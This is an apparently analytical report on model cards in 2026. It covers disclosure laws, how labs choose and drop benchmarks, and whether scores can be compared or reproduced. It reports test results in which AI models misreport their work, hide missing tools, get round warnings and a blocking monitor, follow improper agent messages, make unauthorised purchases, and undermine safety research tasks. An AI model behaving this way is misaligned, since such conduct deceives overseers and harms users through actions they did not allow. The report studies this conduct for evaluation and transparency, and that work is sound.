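California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites by the day they deploy a new frontier model. A model card counts as the report if it contains the required information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

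| Rule | Modalities | Languages | Ordinary capability results | Risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form (since August 2025) | Inputs and outputs, with maximum sizes | Only as a feature of the training data | Not required | Not required |
| EU safety chapter (since August 2025) | Risk tests in the relevant modalities | No general requirement | A general description of capabilities, for the AI Office | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
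| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Outputs only | Languages the model supports | Not required | Public summary with results, from large developers |

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

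The California law would have weakened at least one of the excuses developers gave in 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer can no longer avoid the label by pointing to a better model of its own. It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 would have met that threshold, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model. If xAI's model was above the threshold, xAI could not have waited six weeks to publish its card. Google's argument about previews might still partly hold, because the law exempts access granted mainly to develop or evaluate a model, though a free offer to American college students would be difficult to describe that way.

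### Naming a modality and testing it

The law leaves the choice of ordinary capability tests to the developer, and no rule in the table lists modalities that every developer must cover. The developer names whatever modalities its model supports, and in California only those the model can produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted text, images, audio and video but produced only text, so "text" would have been a complete answer under California's rule.

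A company that names a modality doesn't have to test it for ordinary use, either. Google's April 2025 card listed audio and video but gave no scores for them. The card would have satisfied California's law on this point, had the law existed, and it contained most of what the European form asks for. The EU does require tests in particular modalities when they matter to a severe risk, such as a model manipulating people through speech, but a company could pass such a test without revealing how often its model gets a spoken phone number wrong.

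The second half is better supported. The European safety chapter comes closest to an exception. It names abilities that companies should consider as possible sources of risk, including long-term planning, tool use and handling several modalities. These overlap with skills that customers care about, but companies examine them for danger, largely choose their own tests, and send the details to a regulator.

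Lawmakers had a plausible reason not to require benchmark scores for ordinary skills. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that such scores can help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. A list of benchmarks fixed in law would also soon be out of date, since most of the standard tests of 2023 became too easy for models within about two years. The paper still calls for disclosures on standard topics, so that readers can compare companies and follow each one over time. The laws begin to provide this for catastrophic risk, but a developer can drop a test of ordinary skills from its next card without breaking any of these rules or explaining why.

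## What the cards of 2026 report, lab by lab

No law specifies which ordinary skills a developer must test, so each lab decides for itself, and by late 2026 their choices differed a great deal. Anthropic's cards include a long chapter of capability results. OpenAI's cards cover many of the same activities, such as coding and searching the web, but mostly to check whether the model behaves properly while doing them. OpenAI and Google also publish separate cards for models that specialise in pictures or sound.

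### 476,000 words in 22 cards

*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes an attempt to fit the most useful evidence about each leading model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards for the project, which is on their site, Free Systems. They report a mean length of about 30,700 words for the system cards alone, while the mean for all 22 documents is about 21,600. No more than 15 of the 22 can be system cards at that length, so at least seven must be model cards, which are shorter on average.

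Anthropic's documents are the longest on average and raise the mean length. Free Systems lists GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI's longest system card in the collection, at 28,000 words, which is still below the mean.

The site covers 28 models, some of which share a card, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Nine are from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic, so any average mostly describes those two companies. Meta has three, the newest being Muse Spark 1.3 from September 2026. xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek have one each (Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro), all from July or August.

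The cards differ in content as well as length. Campsie and colleagues found that some labs report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Some cards consist largely of benchmark scores, while others give much more space to safety or the decision to release the model. Two labs can each publish a large table of results and still have few tests in common.

Their claim that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card seems too strong. xAI had already published cards for Grok 4, in August 2025, and for Grok 4.5. The Grok 4 card was only seven pages long, and Grok 4.6 may have the fullest card of the three, but xAI had been documenting its models for a year.

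### What Anthropic and OpenAI each report

The table below compares Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's column is based on its cards for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's newest model. OpenAI's column is based on the card and launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the contents of the GPT-6.2 card, and OpenAI's list of recent cards.

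"Card" means the lab tests the ability and reports on it in a card. "Launch post" means OpenAI gives a score or claims a leading result when it announces the model. "Conduct" means the card covers how safely or honestly the model does something, but not how well. A dash means the ability does not appear in the headings, benchmark lists or launch claims compared here.

| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI |
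|---|---|---|
| Coding | Card | Launch post; conduct in card |
| Mathematics | Card | Launch post |
| Science | Card | Launch post |
| Long documents | Card | – |
| Web research | Card | Launch post; conduct in card |
| Teams of agents | Card | Conduct in card |
| Computer use | Card | Launch post; conduct in card |
| Professional work | Card | Launch post; conduct in card |
| Health | Card | Card |
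| Languages | Card | – |
| Image input | Card | Conduct in card |
| Image output | None; the models produce text | Separate card |
| Audio | – | Separate card |
| Video | – | – |
| Factual accuracy | Card has a section on honesty | Card |
| Cyberattacks | Card | Card |
| Biology | Card | Card |
| Automated AI research | Card | Card |
| Sense of elapsed time | – | – |

Both labs routinely report on ten of these abilities: coding, mathematics, science, web research, computer use, professional work, health, cyberattacks, biology and automated AI research. The table does not show which text skills Google, Meta, xAI, Moonshot or DeepSeek report.

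Only Anthropic lists tests of handling long documents and multiple languages, reading images, and coordinating several agents. Only OpenAI has a chapter on factual errors and separate cards for pictures and, apparently, live conversation. Neither column has an entry for video, but Google publishes cards for its video generators. A sense of elapsed time is the only ability here that none of the three visibly tests.

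### Anthropic's capability chapter

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 reports tests of software engineering, mathematical and scientific reasoning, long context, searching as an agent, coordinating several agents, images and computer use, professional work, languages, healthcare and the life sciences. This is the widest range of ordinary skills in any of the documents compared here.

Many of the tests in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, such as FrontierCode, DRACO and OSWorld, take many steps, and several require the model to produce something that works. In ProgramBench, for example, the grading software runs the model's program through tests that the original program should also pass.

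Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2 goes further in this direction. It has 14 tests, including these nine:

| Test | What the model works on | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 56.3% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 52.6% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
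| WANDR | Searching for information | 68.7% | 82.1% | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| RoboDojo Sim | Robotics in simulation | 27.6% | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 20.8% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Specialist questions | 65.6% | 74.2% | 57.2% | – |
| Chartography, without tools | Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

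Fable 5.2 improves on its predecessor in every row, and by the most in robotics. The Remote Labor Index is probably the most relevant row for someone thinking of handing a whole job to a model, and the best score on it is 41.3%. Anthropic advises customers to start with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

Two of the higher scores depend on lenient scoring rules. Anthropic labels the OSWorld score "partial" and the WANDR score "relaxed". On OSWorld 2.0, the previous version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 lost almost half its score when unfinished tasks earned no credit, so Fable 5.2's strict OSWorld score is probably well below 89.3%.

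On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that is not in the table above, which model ranks first depends on the scoring method. Anthropic reports each model's share of points on a rubric (a marking scheme) and its Elo rating, which is calculated from judges' choices between pairs of answers. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 on the rubric, by 66.1% to 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 has the higher Elo rating, by 1800 to 1785. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so the two models are practically level on that measure.

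### Whose scores are in the table

The cybersecurity and protein design scores under "Fable 5.2" are from Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards. Security teams and life scientists have to apply to Anthropic for access to it. When Fable's safeguards flag a request from anyone else, most Claude applications pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, one of the cybersecurity tests, therefore doesn't describe what an ordinary Fable customer would get. Anthropic labels these scores correctly, but the label is easy to miss in a column headed "Fable 5.2".

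The older model's scores have also changed. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on Chartography without tools in its own card, but 44.8% on the new product page. Anthropic may have repeated the test or changed the settings. The new model's improvement is 30.8 points if each score is taken from the document that launched the model, and 28.6 points on the product page. This 2.2-point difference hardly matters for this test, but many new models beat their predecessors by less than two points on some benchmark.

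Competitors' scores have more gaps than they did in 2023, when six labs had results for nearly the same four tests. GPT-6 Astra has scores on ten of Anthropic's 14 tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven. The only competitor with a score on CyScenarioBench is GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, with 61%. Anthropic notes in a footnote that each lab's scores come from a different set of tasks, so the 15-point gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos could be due to the tasks as much as the models.

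The table has no row for mathematics, health, languages or long documents, although Anthropic tested all four for Opus 5. At launch, Anthropic instead reported that the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These achievements are more impressive than another percentage point on a benchmark, but they show what a model can do at its best, so a customer can't infer from them how often it would fail on an ordinary problem.

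### Biology and AI research in the Mythos 5.2 card

For biology, Anthropic tested people working with the model as well as the model itself. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about rare earths and one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The teams used Mythos 5.2 and submitted reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

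None of the reports has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at identifying which ideas are new and which technical details matter. The 15-day saving is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement, and participants may overrate a tool they have just relied on.

Mowshowitz agrees that these results don't reach Anthropic's next biology threshold, but he wants to know what result would have. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in the 2025 cards. The extra detail about the exercise helps readers understand the results, but it doesn't help them much in checking the decision.

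Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second autonomy threshold, but he points to a METR estimate, published a few days before his article, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The estimate measures effects within a company rather than testing one model, and it is harder to put in a table than a coding score. But if the threshold concerns faster research, the estimate is arguably more direct evidence.

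### OpenAI's card: the same skills, tested for conduct

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on vision, coding, search and communication between agents, but none of them measures how well the model does these things. Under "Vision", OpenAI reports whether the model responds safely when a user combines an image with a request it should refuse. The only score given above for how well Astra reads charts, for example, comes from Anthropic's product page.

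The coding section is about honesty. OpenAI gave its models tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have run checks that were never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, misreported its work four times as often as Astra. For search, OpenAI set a task that would normally need the web, made the search tool unavailable and recorded whether the model's final message disclosed this. Sol's message failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra's. Both comparisons are at maximum reasoning effort.

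OpenAI tested computer use in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe way to finish. The results from this and several related tests are:

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in workplace software, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases | 18.8% | 3.4% |
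| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Engaging with other agents' messages during an unrelated task | 84% | 27% |
| Following improper instructions in those messages | 52% | 0% |

Users get the approval instructions by default, so the second row is closest to what they will experience. The new model's advantage is also smaller in that row. Sol caused more than five times as many unwanted outcomes as Astra without the instructions, but less than three times as many with them. Most of Sol's improvement came from a fall in unauthorised transactions, from 38.0% to 7.4%.

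These results are useful to a company that plans to give a model access to its email. But the company also needs to know whether the model finished the work, since a model that did almost nothing would have a low rate of damage too.

One test of whether models stay on their authorised target used problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a different hacking test. Someone who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the model's limits. OpenAI chose the ExploitGym problems because they were extremely difficult or impossible, so 1.3% is not Astra's usual success rate, and a perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't mean that it can break into anything.

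### Health and factual errors

Health is the main ordinary skill OpenAI measures in the card itself. On HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, a grader checks the model's replies against a list of criteria. Longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts a fixed number of points from the score for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that length.

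HealthBench Professional has a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters over a 2,000-character limit. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. It scored higher than OpenAI's older models with or without the penalty.

On the original HealthBench, adjusting for length puts Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family as Sol. Astra's raw score is 56.9 and Terra's is 58.7, but Astra's replies averaged 1,760 characters and Terra's averaged 2,285. The adjustment takes off 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below it, which raises Astra's score to 58.3 and lowers Terra's to 57.0. OpenAI has a good reason to adjust, since a lab could otherwise raise its score by making its model wordier. But the 2,000-character mark is a choice, and some patients would want the longer reply. OpenAI reports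 both scores and the average lengths, so readers can decide which score to use.

To test factual accuracy, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It removed identifying details, then checked whether the new model made any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than Sol on both counts. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than users would normally see, because a model had already failed in all of these conversations.

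OpenAI has changed the card several times since publishing it on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. It also clarified the limits of its alignment tests, removed a chart that had caused confusion, and added appendices on two smaller models and a line of always-on agents called dots. A dated change log at the top of the card lists these changes. This is a clear improvement on xAI's handling of the Grok 4 card in 2025, when a paragraph about outside testing disappeared without notice. It still helps to check the version date before quoting a score from such a card.

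### How the GPT-6.2 card differs

In November, OpenAI moved dangerous capabilities from the tenth chapter of its model card to the second. The GPT-6.2 card now covers biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks before general model behaviour. It rates two models, whose ratings differ only on AI self-improvement: Astra reached the High threshold, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

OpenAI also puts some unwelcome results in the overview. For example, Mowshowitz reports that the model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that it became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), a problem OpenAI noticed and tried to correct before release. He also reports that scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High threshold and rose slightly on those for the Critical threshold. A launch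 post would probably give little space to declines like these, but they are harder to leave out of the card because it has fixed chapters for these risks.

Both labs now seem to use an overall capability score as evidence about automated AI research. Mowshowitz's outline of the GPT-6.2 card lists the "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" directly after AI self-improvement, and his outline of the Mythos 5.2 card lists "AECI" directly after autonomy. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single number makes it easier to see whether progress is speeding up, but it reflects only the skills its benchmarks test.

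### Pictures, sound and video have their own cards

In 2024, OpenAI covered GPT-4o's text, image and speech abilities in a single card. In 2026, much of that kind of information is in separate documents about specialised models. OpenAI's index of these documents, *Deployment safety*, includes cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and for GPT-Live-1.1, which appears from its name to be a model for live conversation. OpenAI says the Images card covers capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and ways of tracing where an image came from.

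Google has taken this furthest. Its index describes model cards as overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated", and lists these specialised ones among the most recent:

| Kind of model | Google's cards | Last updated |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Nano Banana 2.1 | October 2026 |
| Conversation and text-to-speech | Gemini 3.8 Audio | September 2026 |
| Transcription and live translation | Gemini 3.5 Audio | August 2026 |
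| Music | Lyria 3.5 | July 2026 |
| Video | Veo 3.1 Lite | April 2026 |
| Robots | Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | July 2026 |

The labs therefore publish more about modalities than the gaps in their main cards suggest. A lab with a separate image-generation model can reasonably describe it in a separate card, and a voice model needs tests that would make no sense for a model that only produces text.

But a separate audio card describes a separate model. The newest audio card in Google's index belongs to the 3.8 generation, while Google's newest general model with a card is Gemini 4 Argon. A good transcription score for one would not show how well the other handles a recording. Customers who speak to an assistant also have to know which model it uses, and the product's name may not make this clear.

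Anthropic has less to divide up because its models produce only text. But Anthropic advertises on the Fable 5.2 product page that the model can make animations and educational videos with sound by writing code. No benchmark in its table measures the quality of these videos. Such a test seems possible, since BenchCAD scores the solid object that the model's code produces.

Robotics, by contrast, has been added to the results for a general model. Anthropic ran RoboDojo Sim itself, and Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. Because the test is simulated, the result is weaker evidence about a physical robot. Google's robotics models have had their own cards since 2025.

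### No row for elapsed time

None of the benchmark tables, capability lists or chapter headings compared above has an entry for a model's sense of elapsed time. Several results involve hours or days, but they don't test this. Anthropic labels its protein-design test "24 hr" and promotes Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days. METR's time horizon also concerns the length of tasks.

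In each of these cases, a person or a clock outside the model tracks the time. An agent can work for three days without being able to tell whether it started an hour ago or last week. To test time perception, a lab would have to ask the model how long it had been working, or tell it to stop after ten minutes and measure how close it came.

A lab may already be testing indirectly how well a model judges time. If a benchmark has a deadline, a model that misjudges the time will sometimes submit its work late and lose points. This lowers its score for protein design or software engineering, and a reader can't tell those lost points from points lost to mistakes in the science or the code.

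## Why a test enters a card and why it leaves

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its card for Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September. Between the two, Anthropic dropped 21 tests from the capability chapter without replacing them, and gave a clear reason for only one. So an ability may be missing from a card because the lab stopped reporting it, and a reader couldn't tell this from the latest card alone.

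### Twelve weeks of changes at Anthropic

The table shows some of the tests that have left the cards. Each score is the best that Anthropic reported in June for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which is the same model with looser safeguards.

| Test | What the model does | June score | Last card | Reason given in June or September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 94.1% | June | Saturated |
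| USAMO 2026 | Writes proofs for the US mathematics olympiad | 99.8% | June | None |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine business for a year | $5,680 | June | None |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Draws floor plans from photos of flats | 38.6% | June | None |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operates a computer | 85.0% | June | None; OSWorld 2.0 took its place |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in Python projects | 95.5% | July | None |
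| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the web | 93.3% | July | None |
| RiemannBench | Solves research-level mathematics problems | 55.0% | July | None |

The contents list of Anthropic's July card, for Claude Opus 5, already lacks 15 of the 21 tests, and the other six were gone by September. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad replaced the American olympiad in July, then disappeared too.

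Six tests were added over the same period, including DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, returned in September after being absent in June; Anthropic had reported it for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Many of the tests that remained appeared in a new version.

### Saturation

At least ten of the 21 dropped tests were close to their ceiling, with best scores above 90%. Anthropic explained the removal of only one, GPQA Diamond. In June it called the test saturated and said it planned to stop reporting it, and the next two cards have no heading for it.

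SWE-bench Verified had been losing its usefulness for some time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected the published scores of 34 models from ten labs up to March 2026. The top five scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 1.3 points. The test has 500 problems, so six or seven bug fixes separated first place from fifth. The same five models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, which Anthropic declared saturated about three months later.

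Saturation doesn't explain every removal, and Anthropic doesn't consistently remove tests with very high scores. The September card leaves out Blueprint-Bench 2, which had plenty of room left, since people score 58.6% on it. Anthropic had introduced it in June as one of three new image tests with "substantial headroom for improvement", and the other two are still in the card. RiemannBench was also removed, although it was barely half solved. Yet Anthropic still reports a multilingual version of MMLU, on which Fable 5.1 scores 94.0%, up from 93.6%, and the first version of ARC-AGI, where the score is 97.5%.

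### Errors and leaked answers

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after people had checked that its problems were solvable, and the test became a standard row in launch tables. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the test as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a harder related test, SWE-bench Pro.

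Besides being contaminated, the benchmark contained flawed problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its older model o3 did not solve consistently. According to the website Useful Machines, 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws in the problem description or in the tests that grade the answer. Those 82 problems are about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Some of the flawed tests reject code that works.

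This makes the 95.5% for Mythos 5 look odd. That score means the model failed only 22 or 23 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 flawed ones. Perhaps many of the flaws made a problem harder without making it impossible. The model may also have seen some of the answers. Anthropic refers readers to an earlier card for its check on memorisation.

Others reached similar conclusions about the test. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed", and in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* the Center for AI Safety says it is following developers to the harder test. Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified for another five months, up to the Opus 5 card in July.

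The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, is also quickly becoming less useful. A later OpenAI article reports that the best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By November 2026 there was a second version with a "Hard" setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists scores on it for three models in its launch table, all above 80%.

DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch so that no model could have seen the answers. That deals with contamination, but the test has the other fault that OpenAI found. Anthropic read through failed attempts and concluded that the hidden tests often fit only one particular solution. Fable 5.1 sometimes failed because it had checked its inputs more carefully than the task required. (Anthropic has an interest in this reading, since it implies that its 67.4% is too low.)

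A test can stay in use after errors are found in it. In June, Anthropic estimated that about a quarter of the tasks in Toolathlon, a test of using office and shopping software, could not be completed as published. The test's developers reviewed every task, and Anthropic adopted the repaired version.

### What customers want the model to do

Anthropic's clearest explanation of why it adds tests is about image tests. In June it wrote that its three new ones involved practical tasks that "better reflect how models are deployed in professional settings". It contrasted them with tests it had traditionally reported, and named three: reading charts from scientific papers, reading biology figures, and finding buttons on a screen. By July it no longer reported any of those three older tests.

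Companies that build products on language models now write many of the tests. Harvey, which sells software to lawyers, made the Legal Agent Benchmark, which gives the model a folder of documents and a terse request like one a partner might send to a junior colleague. Zapier based AutomationBench on its customers' workflows, and the code editor Cursor has a benchmark drawn partly from real use. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 also included results from tests that customers with early access had run.

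These tests are more realistic than a school exam, and a buyer can understand the results. On the legal test, for example, a file counts as a success only if it meets all of its criteria, of which there are a median of 56. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the individual criteria but produced a fully acceptable file only 19.1% of the time, which is a useful difference for a law firm to know about. But these tests cover only work that somebody already pays for, and it isn't obvious which company would build one for an ability that no product depends on yet.

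### What rivals have in their tables

A score means more next to a competitor's, so labs have a reason to choose tests that other companies' models have taken. In 2023, labs copied competitors' scores from one another's reports. Outside groups now supply many of these scores. The summary table in the Fable 5.1 card has 14 rows, and GPT-5.6 Sol has a score in eight of them. For at least seven of those eight, an outside organisation runs the test on every company's models or keeps a public leaderboard. If no outside organisation does this for a test, a lab may have no competitor's score to report.

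New tests can spread quickly under these conditions. Two months after the Fable 5.1 card, Thinking Machines Lab, a much smaller developer, compared Inkling 2 Small with four other models on six coding and research tests, including DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench-Science. Inkling did not come first on any of them. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 5.7%, and the best model scored only 12.9%. Thinking Machines published even this low score, presumably because it wanted to appear in the same table as better-known models, even in second or third place.

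### Cost, and changes to the product

Testing has become expensive because the tasks have become long. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 engineering tasks and runs each one five times. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a task, so a single model's row in a table can take up to 3,400 hours of work.

Labs sometimes shrink or skip tests to save work. For BenchCAD, the test on mechanical parts, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on 17,874 files, five times each. Three months later it used a random 1,000 of the files, because it had found that the smaller set gave almost the same score. The Opus 5 card says that Anthropic may also skip laborious risk tests for models that don't advance the frontier, when the result is unlikely to change its assessment. One example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

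Product changes can also spoil a test. In June, Anthropic gave no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5, because the test involves rebuilding a compiled program and Fable's cybersecurity safeguards block that kind of work. Fable scored lower than Mythos on the biology figures because its safeguards reacted to the subject of the pictures, so the test no longer measured how well the model reads images. It was one of the three tests that Anthropic had dropped by July.

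A developer can test a model only on the kinds of input it accepts. Thinking Machines Lab lists image input for Inkling 2 Small, and the model's launch post has a section on vision but none on sound.

### Do labs hide their bad results?

In the best-documented case, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

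Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch. Providers could test variants privately and publish only the result they liked. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance would have put the highest score about two standard deviations above their true level. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, but the arithmetic applies to any lab that runs many tests or versions and publishes only the best result.

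Anthropic's two cards are weaker evidence of this. Some of the tests that the later card dropped had gone badly. Fable 5 earned slightly less than Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench and came second to a Google model on a test of financial research. But it led on Blueprint-Bench 2, which the later card also dropped. That card, published in September, also includes several unflattering results. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on FrontierCode, and it scored 90.0% on the harder version of ARC-AGI, against 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic ran other tests and didn't report them.

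The pattern is clearer for whole subjects than for single tests. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index found that standardised tests of responsible AI, such as those for bias or truthfulness, were still rare among the major developers, although nearly all reported the usual capability benchmarks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders. The developers wrote little about social effects, and they wrote less over time about bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly but could not find out what only the developer knows, such as where the data came from. In interviews, developers said they tended to give such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

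How a card presents a result also matters. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, cites a UK government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. The card includes this result, but Simula objects that Anthropic put it under a reassuring headline. Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

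### Comparing one card with the next

When a test survives, its scores often can't be compared with the previous card's. These are results for the same model in June and September, with no retraining in between:

| Test | Model | June card | September card | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf, without tools | Fable 5 | 29.8% | 82.7% | Partial credit; Anthropic ran the test instead of its maker |
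| Toolathlon | Mythos 5 | 61.7% | 79.3% | Repaired tasks |
| FrontierCode, main set | Fable 5 | 46.3% | 53.5% | New version of the test |
| GDPval-AA (rating) | Fable 5 | 1932 | 1723 | New version of the test |

Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% on the repaired Toolathlon tasks, slightly behind Mythos 5 at 79.3%. Part of that gap may be due to safeguards, which were on for Fable 5.1 and off for Mythos 5. A reader who took Mythos 5's score from its older card, before the tasks were repaired, would instead conclude that Fable 5.1 had improved by 16 points. The comparison on the repaired tasks is possible because Anthropic printed both scores side by side in September.

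The amount of computing a model may use on a problem also affects its score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models much larger allowances than usual on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, they allowed 5 million tokens, while a typical published allowance is 64,000. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space and submit answers repeatedly. In addition, they used two sets of cybersecurity results covering an overlapping group of models.

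Scores on that exam, hard mathematics, command-line tasks and cyberattacks kept rising well past the usual token limit. Newer models generally reached higher scores when they could use more tokens. A low fixed limit therefore underestimates new models, possibly by more with each generation. The absolute scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, since in half of the main runs the software marked each answer right or wrong and let the model try again. But the finding casts doubt on any table that compares two labs' scores without giving the token limits. Anthropic capped its runs on the exam at a million tokens, about sixteen times the typical limit.

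McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of score against the amount of computing used, and comparing models over the same range. Anthropic already plots score against cost for many of its tests, which partly meets this recommendation.

### Can outsiders repeat the results?

Outsiders often can't reproduce the results in model cards. Simula compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and some from OpenAI and Google. Several of the strongest results depended on Anthropic's internal software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. All three companies reported results that outsiders could not reproduce. Simula credited Anthropic with disclosing more than the other two about contamination and how it compares models, but noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

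Anthropic admits some of this in the card. The longest problems in one test of long documents exceed the million tokens that Anthropic's public service accepts, and some questions in Humanity's Last Exam take the model longer than the hour that the service allows. Anthropic, in turn, could not reproduce the higher scores that Surge AI got when it tested Fable 5 on GDP.pdf, which Surge made.

When Simula published its analysis, nobody could have repeated it, because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using the two models and Anthropic had shut them down for everyone.

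Keeping some tests private makes sense because public answers can leak into training data, as SWE-bench Verified's did. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps part of ARC-AGI out of general circulation so that comparisons are consistent and fair, and Zapier ranks models on tasks it has never published. Both run their hidden tasks on every company's models, so a lab can't easily tune its model to the tasks or choose its best attempt. Anthropic wrote many of its life-science tests itself, and it also runs them and reports the scores, so readers get the same protection against leaks but no independent check on the results.

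### Audit cards

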